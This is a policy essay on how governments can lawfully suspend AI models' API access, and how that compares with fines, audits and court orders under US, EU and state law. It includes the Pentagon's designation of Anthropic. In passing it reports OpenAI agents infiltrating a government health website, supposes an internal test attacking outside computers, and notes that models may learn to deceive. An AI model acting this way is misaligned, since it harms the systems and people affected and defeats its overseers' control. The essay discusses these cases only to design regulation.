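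Courts decide what procedure the government owes a person by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much a better procedure would help, and the burden it would put on the government. In an emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing, but it must hold one soon afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing, but ruled against the state because its law didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards.

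Companies keep the right to rebut the evidence against them even when the government acts on national security grounds. A presidential order made Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to rebut it. An AI developer could claim the same right, and officials could still keep their most sensitive test results secret.

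Customers are in a weaker position. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew their nursing home's certification, although many would have to move. By the same reasoning, the mathematics firm would have no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the model it depends on. If legislators want such firms to have a hearing, they will have to write that into the law.

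### Pressure without an order

Officials can avoid these requirements by asking a company to cut someone off instead of ordering it to. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, urged insurers to reconsider doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA said she also offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

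In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Officials can still criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it. The case was at an early stage, so the Court assumed the NRA's account was true. It considered Vullo's power over the insurers, what she said to them and how they reacted.

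This rule would protect, for example, a newspaper that officials disliked if they threatened an AI developer with export controls unless it closed the newspaper's account. It would do much less for a customer that officials suspected of hacking, because it concerns speech. The customer would also have to show that official pressure caused the cut-off, which is difficult when the developer can say it was enforcing its own terms. A duty to record every government request to close an account, and to tell the customer about it unless a judge agrees to a delay, would make such pressure much easier to prove.

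### Competitors that act together

A shared list of banned customers, like the card industry's list of merchants, could amount to an agreement among competitors not to sell to someone. Such agreements are suspect under US competition law.

Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, relied on direct telephone lines to member firms of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1959 the Exchange told its members to disconnect him, without giving him notice or a hearing, and refused to explain why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the Exchange had broken competition law. Congress had given the Exchange a duty to supervise its members, but that duty didn't excuse a collective boycott without fair procedure. Silver was in much the same position as a company whose API keys all stop working at once.

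*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) limited the effect of this ruling. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member, also without a hearing. The Supreme Court said the lack of a hearing didn't make the expulsion illegal, because no statute gave the cooperative a regulatory role that had to be justified by fair procedure. A court should condemn the expulsion without a detailed inquiry only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. Otherwise it should weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

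A few frontier developers and cloud platforms acting together could well control something that competitors need. Offering notice and an appeal would help the companies show that their shared ban list was reasonable, but wouldn't guarantee that it was legal. The list's purpose would also matter. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that had boycotted shops selling copies of its members' designs, even though the guild said it was preventing piracy. Developers that jointly banned companies suspected of distilling their models would have a similar problem. A list limited to customers proven to have carried out cyberattacks or weapons work would be much easier to defend.

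Ball points out that developers may break competition law just by sharing safety information, and suggests that a government or private body act as intermediary. That body could warn each developer about an account and let the developer decide independently how to respond. If legislators want every developer to refuse the same customer, they should give a public authority the power to order it.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

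The dispute over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic shows how courts have reviewed a rushed national-security decision about an AI company. The designation restricted who could use Anthropic's models in defence work but didn't order the company to switch anything off. Governments also have more freedom to choose their own suppliers than to stop a company from selling to others, so the Pentagon had a relatively easy case to defend.

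On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow "all lawful use" of its Claude models, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they were removing the company from the federal supply chain. In his formal determination on 3 March, Hegseth found that the matter was urgent and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. His department then gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

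The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, 23 days after the determination. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

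The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the first designation because the statute behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", not a company enforcing its contract in good faith. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". The court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

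On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It accepted Hegseth's decision to stop using Claude entirely rather than review each use, and attributed the ban to the contract dispute, not to Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct.

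The majority's reading could make API enforcement riskier for the companies that carry it out. National Law Review warns that the government could call a software provider a supply-chain risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. By that logic, a developer that built a reliable way to revoke access would give the Pentagon a reason to exclude it. A law that requires developers to be able to cut off access should say that this ability doesn't count against them.

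The case also shows that a late hearing can achieve little. The D.C. Circuit ruled 206 days after Hegseth's determination. If the 180 days for removing Claude ran from the same date, that period had ended nearly four weeks before the ruling. The court held that Anthropic's chance to respond after the decision was enough. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic complains that the majority excused missing steps because an earlier response wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind. That excuse is weak because officials who have already decided can nearly always say the same.

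Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). It was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. For now, Anthropic has a permanent injunction against one designation, while the other remains in force.

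The D.C. Circuit struck down an emergency Energy Department order that kept a Michigan coal plant open, and on 4 December it refused to reconsider, according to Goldberg (2026) in *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*. The department first issued the order in May 2025 for 90 days and then kept renewing it, which shows that an expiry date does little to limit an order that officials can renew.

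### A procedure for emergency orders

A law on emergency cut-offs could start from ARI's 72-hour limit and add the details the blueprint leaves open. A named senior official would sign each order. The times below are rough estimates for an agency that has already prepared its tests and forms.

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Written grounds: the order names the model version, the danger, the access points and what would end the order. A judge sees any secret evidence. | An order so vague or broad that companies can't tell whom to cut off or what to fix | About two hours |
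| Evidence threshold: a test indicates that the model adds a serious danger beyond that of models people can already use. | Withdrawing one model for a flaw that its competitors share | About four hours, or none during an attack, when the test can follow the order |
| Automatic lapse: the order ends after 72 hours unless the government goes to court, and 14 days after that unless a judge confirms it. | A temporary order that continues because nobody has to end it | None at first, but a dangerous model may return if the court is slow |
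| Hearing date: the developer and affected customers can speak within seven days of the order. | A hearing that comes after the damage is done | None before the cut-off, but it takes engineers away from fixing the model |
| Continuity: approved essential users keep limited access or move to a substitute. | Hospitals and security teams losing service along with everyone else | Minutes with a list prepared in advance, days without one |
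| Published statistics: the agency reports its orders, their length and their outcomes twice a year. | Repeated mistakes that nobody outside the agency can see | None |

The first two safeguards would delay a typical order by about six hours. If an open-weight model would catch up in four months, six hours is about 0.2% of the time the cut-off could be useful. That delay could matter a great deal during a live attack, so the official should be able to act on a one-paragraph order and supply the test results the next day.

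The evidence threshold needs careful wording. In US law, "substantial evidence" can mean little more than what a reasonable person might accept, so a judge could approve an order on little evidence. ARI's "imminent" standard is too strict, because someone might need months to build a biological weapon with a model's help. A better test is how much the model raises the chance of severe harm. A small increase could justify withdrawing a model that helps with a pandemic weapon, but not one that finds ordinary software bugs.

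The 14-day limit comes from the federal rule on temporary restraining orders, which a judge can issue before hearing the other side. Here the government couldn't renew a lapsed order without new evidence. The judge could also confirm only part of an order, for example by keeping one capability blocked and restoring access to the rest of the model.

Under these rules, the government would have had to take its June order to court by 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June, and Anthropic would have had a hearing by Friday 19 June. The order could still have lasted until 29 June without a ruling, only a day less than the controls actually lasted. But officials would have had to explain on the third day why Fable was more dangerous than the weaker models that found the same flaws.

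Keeping service running for essential users is the hardest safeguard to get right, because every exception leaves an access point open. The agency should approve these users before an emergency, hold them to the same security standards as customers in the upper access tiers, and be able to remove an exception at once if an attacker is using it. Exceptions should go mainly to users with no adequate substitute, such as a team using the withdrawn model to repair software under attack. A hospital that uses the model only to summarise notes can switch to an older one.

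The agency should publish statistics on how many orders lapsed, how many orders judges overturned, and how long customers waited for service to return after an order ended. It could withhold technical details of a flaw until the developer had fixed it. It should also publish the terms of settlements. Developers may settle to get their models back sooner, so a low number of overturned orders wouldn't prove that the agency was usually right.

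## How API control compares with fines, inspections and courts

Most breaches of AI law, such as publishing a misleading safety report, skipping an audit or filing a form late, aren't emergencies that call for taking a model offline. Governments already have fines, inspections and court orders for such breaches. These tools work more slowly than an API cut-off, but they usually harm fewer people who did nothing wrong.

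### Penalties and powers now in law

The EU has the heaviest fines. The AI Act's current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 101*, lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with €100 million in sales could in theory be fined 15% of that. The Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, show it the preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

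A provider risks this fine if it breaks the Act's rules, withholds or misstates information, refuses to let officials evaluate a model, or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it and recalling it among these measures. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The Act calls it a power to "request", but because refusing can lead to a fine of 3% of turnover, a request is close to an order.

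The article sets a lower bar for withdrawing a model than for making it safer. The Commission can request safety measures against a large-scale risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can request a withdrawal if it considers this "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably still ask whether a milder measure would have worked. Under the EU's market surveillance rules, which the Act extends to model providers, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond first, unless the matter is too urgent. The Commission can also settle a case by making the provider's own safety commitments legally binding.

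California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It lets the state's attorney general sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The penalties apply to missing or inadequate documents, false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unreported safety incidents, and failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. The law doesn't give the state the power to suspend a model.

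The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* penalises the same four failures, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that operates without the required disclosure statement faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. In both states, the main penalty clauses cover only large developers.

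Legislators in both states had considered much higher penalties. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's original figures as $10 million and $30 million. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives its limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing could have been fined $100 million for a first violation, 100 times SB 53's final maximum of $1 million.

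Illinois adopted New York's penalties in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the terms. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may ban copying and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

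The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of qualified firms, because financial auditors lack knowledge of AI safety and many safety researchers have never done a formal audit.

The Australian government wants its own regulator. On 10 November 2026 it announced a plan to make frontier developers secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government promised "significant penalties" but gave no amounts, thresholds or start date. The same day, the government released recommendations from a review of how OpenAI agents had infiltrated a government health website. It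 called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

Most of these laws are too new to judge by their results, so for now any comparison has to rely mainly on what they allow. New York's and Illinois's don't take effect until January 2027, and the Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models only since August. Even California was still making basic decisions in November 2026, such as how detailed safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026).

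### Seven tests

The table compares an API cut-off with fines, inspections and court orders. "Court order" here means an order to do or stop doing something, since courts can also impose or review fines.

| Test | API cut-off | Fine | Inspection or audit | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours after a decision | Months to years | Days if officials can demand access, up to a year for annual audits | Days for a temporary order, months for a final one |
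| Precision | High against one customer, low against a whole model | High: only the offender pays | High: it can examine one team or process | As narrow as the judge can describe |
| Reach | Anyone who depends on the provider's server | Companies with money or business within the authority's reach | Internal work, if the developer opens its records | People and companies that the court can punish for disobeying |
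| Cost to the offender | Grows every day | Capped by law | Fees and staff time | Depends on what the offender has to stop |
| Harm to bystanders | Potentially very high | Low | Low, unless secrets leak | Depends on the order |
| Need for proof | Suspicion can be enough for a short suspension | Proof of a breach, and in the EU of intent or negligence | Little to begin, because it gathers the proof | Enough to persuade a judge |
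| Legitimacy | Weak if a company decides alone, stronger under a law with court review | Strong, with a hearing and an appeal | Fairly strong if the inspector is independent | Strongest, because a judge decides |

Fines are too slow to stop an attack. Under a similar procedure in the Digital Services Act, the European Commission took two years to fine the social network X €120 million after opening proceedings in December 2023. Open-weight models could catch up with a closed model several times in that period. But a slow fine can still change behaviour if developers expect to pay it.

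Temporary court orders come closest to an API cut-off in speed. California's AI law provides for them only when an employee claims retaliation, and New York's doesn't mention them. But both statutes preserve remedies under other laws, and both states' attorneys general can ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. A judge might use that power to order a developer to publish a missing report. Taking a model offline would be harder to justify, especially when the legislature chose a penalty of $1 million.

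A provider can suspend an account quickly, on a suspicion, because it can restore the account the next day if it was wrong. A fine should require stronger evidence. It makes sense to suspend access briefly to prevent harm while investigators find out what happened, and to decide on punishment afterwards.

Whether API control or a fine is more precise depends on who broke the rules. If a fraudster has an API account, the provider can close it without affecting other customers, whereas a fine is useless if nobody can find the fraudster. If the developer is the offender, a fine is more precise, because withdrawing the model would affect every school and hospital that uses it. The fine affects only the company, unless it raises its prices in response.

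Fines also reach some developers that an API cut-off can't. A company that publishes a dangerous model's weights can't take them back, but a regulator can still fine it, and the prospect of a fine may stop the next company from publishing. Fines work only if the company has something to lose in the country, so they would have done little against DeepSeek in Germany.

### How a suspension compares with a fine

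The maximum EU fine of 3% equals about 11 days of a company's revenue (0.03 × 365). To compare this with a suspension, let s be the share of revenue that the suspended model earns. Each day offline then costs the company s days of revenue, so the suspension costs more than the fine after

11 ÷ s days.

A shutdown would cost the company as much as the maximum fine after about 37 days if the model earns 30% of the company's revenue, or after about 220 days if it earns 5%. A 19-day shutdown like Fable 5's would cost that much only if the model would have earned about 58% of the company's revenue.

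The state penalties are much smaller. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which a firm with annual revenue of $500 million earns in about 17.5 hours and one with $50 billion earns within eleven minutes. Suspending a model that brings in 30% of the smaller firm's revenue would cost the firm more than the $1 million penalty after about two and a half days. The $1,000 daily penalty for failing to file equals about a minute of the smaller firm's revenue.

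These calculations assume that every breach is caught. If regulators discover and punish one breach in four, the average cost of a breach falls from 11 days of revenue to less than three, even if every offender they catch pays the maximum. When breaches are hidden, the average cost of suspensions per breach falls in the same way.

The calculation also counts all lost revenue as lost profit. If half the model's revenue normally pays for computing that the company can save or reuse, a suspension takes 73 days to match the fine, not 37. It takes longer if customers switch to the developer's older models. But some customers may leave for good. If the suspended model earned 30% of the company's revenue and a tenth of that business never returned, the company would lose another 3% of its revenue in the following year, as much as a second maximum fine.

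The largest omission is the loss to users. If the firm earning $500 million has a model offline for 37 days, it loses about $15 million, the same as a 3% fine. But if every dollar deployers pay for the model supports four dollars of their own sales, they lose around $60 million in sales. The fine would have put the same pressure on the developer, cost the deployers nothing and brought the government $15 million. Suspension is therefore a poor punishment, though it can be the right way to prevent harm.

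Combining costly suspensions with small fines can also encourage firms to hide serious incidents. If the same firm discovered one and expected a 30-day suspension for reporting it, reporting would cost about $12 million in revenue. New York's penalty for a first failure to report is at most $1 million, so a manager who considered only the money would not report the incident.

One answer is to protect companies that report promptly. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended wider "limited use protections", which restrict how officials can use a company's voluntary disclosures in enforcement against it. The government didn't mention them in its November plan, but it accepted a separate recommendation to explore something similar, according to Piper Alderman. Such protection could reasonably cover fines, but it shouldn't prevent a suspension, because a developer's honesty doesn't make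 its model less dangerous. The fine for hiding an incident also has to be much larger than the revenue a company could save by doing so.

### Should the law govern uses instead?

Some people would regulate how models are used, but not the models themselves. They argue that this lets developers experiment without licences or technical standards. It would also make much API enforcement unnecessary, because the authority would pursue whoever misused the model.

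This works well when legislators can name the harmful use in advance. The EU, for example, generally bans AI systems that infer pupils' emotions in schools. If the mathematics firm added a webcam feature that did this, the authorities could fine it without involving the model's developer or the developer's other customers. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* gives the maximum fine for banned practices as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although the Act applies the lower figure to small companies.

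*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules on uses can burden far more people than rules on developers. It examines HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected access to jobs, insurance, education and other services. It defined decisions so broadly that an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the ad.

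They also point out that some dangers arise while a developer is training a model. Customers generally can't tell whether a model has learned to deceive people, and may be deceived themselves, so punishing them for how they used the model would make no sense.

Prosecuting someone after a fraud may deter others and recover some of the money, but after a biological attack it is too late. Laws on how AI is used are the right response to most misuse, including fraud and discrimination, and API control can support them by stopping a known offender from continuing. For the few capabilities that could cause a catastrophe in a single use, the law has to restrict access beforehand.

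### Should the law govern companies instead?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems. A law might, for example, cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general AI. Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators can understand a budget more easily than a training method.

The argument is strong against compute thresholds. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under SB 1047. Compute is also hard to count, because officials would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data.

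Some serious failures don't concern any particular model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has it. Neither model might justify a cut-off on its own, but someone inside the company could combine them.

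Frontier AI has been compared with banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a medicine that has already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does. The banking comparison suits hosted models particularly well because the developer can change their safeguards at any time.

However, a law can impose duties on companies and still let officials withdraw a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves distinguish between what brings a company under a law and what the law then requires, and the choice of sanction is separate from both. If officials could act only against the whole company, they might have to choose between a fine that leaves a dangerous model online and an order that stops everything the company sells. It seems best to place general safety duties on companies but aim emergency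 cut-offs at particular models or capabilities.

A spending threshold has another gap. If models well behind the frontier become dangerous, a company could build one for far less than $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. Cloud platforms could refuse to host such a model, but they could not control copies on other people's computers.

### Matching the tool to the breach

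When a deployer misuses a model, the provider should normally act first. It can remove the capability involved, or revoke the key if the whole product is fraudulent, and it can preserve its records for investigators. Prosecutors or regulators can then decide on a punishment. The California, New York and Illinois laws are of little use against deployers because their duties fall on developers, so the state would have to use ordinary laws on fraud, computer crime or consumer protection.

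A false safety report calls for a fine or a lawsuit. The main question is what the developer knew, and internal emails are more likely than API traffic to show that. California and New York also excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so investigators need evidence from inside the company. Illinois's auditors may find some of it, and employees may provide more. California lets employees who work on serious safety risks sue if their employer retaliates against them, as Wilson Sonsini explains.

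Suspending the model would punish its customers without correcting the report. But if the report concealed a dangerous ability, such as giving detailed help with a nerve agent, officials should block that ability while they investigate, because it is dangerous regardless of why the report was wrong.

Policing unsafe work inside a developer is mainly a job for inspectors, since there is no customer to disconnect. California and New York require large developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use and to send the state regular summaries. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced systems and help the state review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. To find problems that a developer hasn't noticed or admitted, inspectors would need access to its logs and staff as well as its summaries.

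Penalising a developer for breaking its own framework means that the less it promises, the less it can be fined for. New York partly addresses this problem by asking developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California asks only how they approach it. A regulator could go further and set minimum commitments for internal work, such as separate credentials for every agent and a person who can stop a test at any hour.

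If an inspector finds an internal test attacking outside computers, someone has to stop it immediately. The developer's engineers can do so fastest. If the developer rents its computers, an official with the right powers could also order the cloud company to halt the job. This resembles API control, except that the developer's supplier cuts off access.

### Laws that set the duty and providers that carry out the sanction

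These tools work best together. A law can define the duty, an inspector can find the breach, a public official can order a cut-off, and the API provider can carry it out. A provider that refuses can be fined, and a court can review the official's decision. This arrangement uses the provider's ability to act quickly without letting a company with a commercial interest decide what counts as a breach.

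The EU already has most of this arrangement. Suppose the Commission suspects that the model behind the mathematics helper can give real help with a chemical weapon. The AI Act lets it request API access to evaluate the model. If the evaluation confirms the danger, the Commission can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. To comply, the developer would refuse requests for that version and tell the cloud platforms to do the same. Officials could check this by sending test requests from ordinary accounts.

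The threat behind the Commission's request may be too weak. If the model earns 30% of the developer's revenue, the developer takes in more than the maximum fine by selling it for another 37 days. Lawsuits and bad publicity would deter many companies, but a law shouldn't depend on that. The European Commission's text mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in explaining how to set the amount of a fine, but it doesn't give a daily rate.

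A daily penalty should exceed what the model earns each day. For the firm earning $500 million, a model that brings in 30% of revenue earns about $411,000 a day, more than 400 times New York's daily penalty for not filing. The Digital Services Act's limit on daily penalties, 5% of average daily turnover, would also be too low, because the developer would still keep model revenue equal to 25% of its turnover. The law could set the penalty at, say, one and a half times the model's daily revenue. Officials can easily detect this kind of refusal, so the developer would be unlikely to escape the penalty.

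Providers also need a reason to avoid excessive cut-offs. If a law fines them for every abuser they miss but never for an innocent customer they disconnect, they will disconnect almost everyone their detectors flag. The law could penalise cut-offs that no reasonable provider would have made, and not treat the number of closed accounts as evidence of compliance. Customers would still need notice and a way to appeal.

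The provider is also a poor choice to carry out a sanction against itself. It might claim to have withdrawn a model while still using it internally, and test requests from outside wouldn't reveal this. Cloud platforms can help by stopping their own sales of the model, but only inspectors can check whether the provider's staff are still using it.

US states have set duties for developers but haven't given themselves a clear power to withdraw a model. In June 2026 the federal Commerce Department took two models offline without having published the standard they had failed to meet. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits and tests before release, and create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. A federal law could link developers' duties to a power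 of withdrawal by stating which dangers justify a withdrawal, who can order one, and what a developer pays for each day it refuses to comply.
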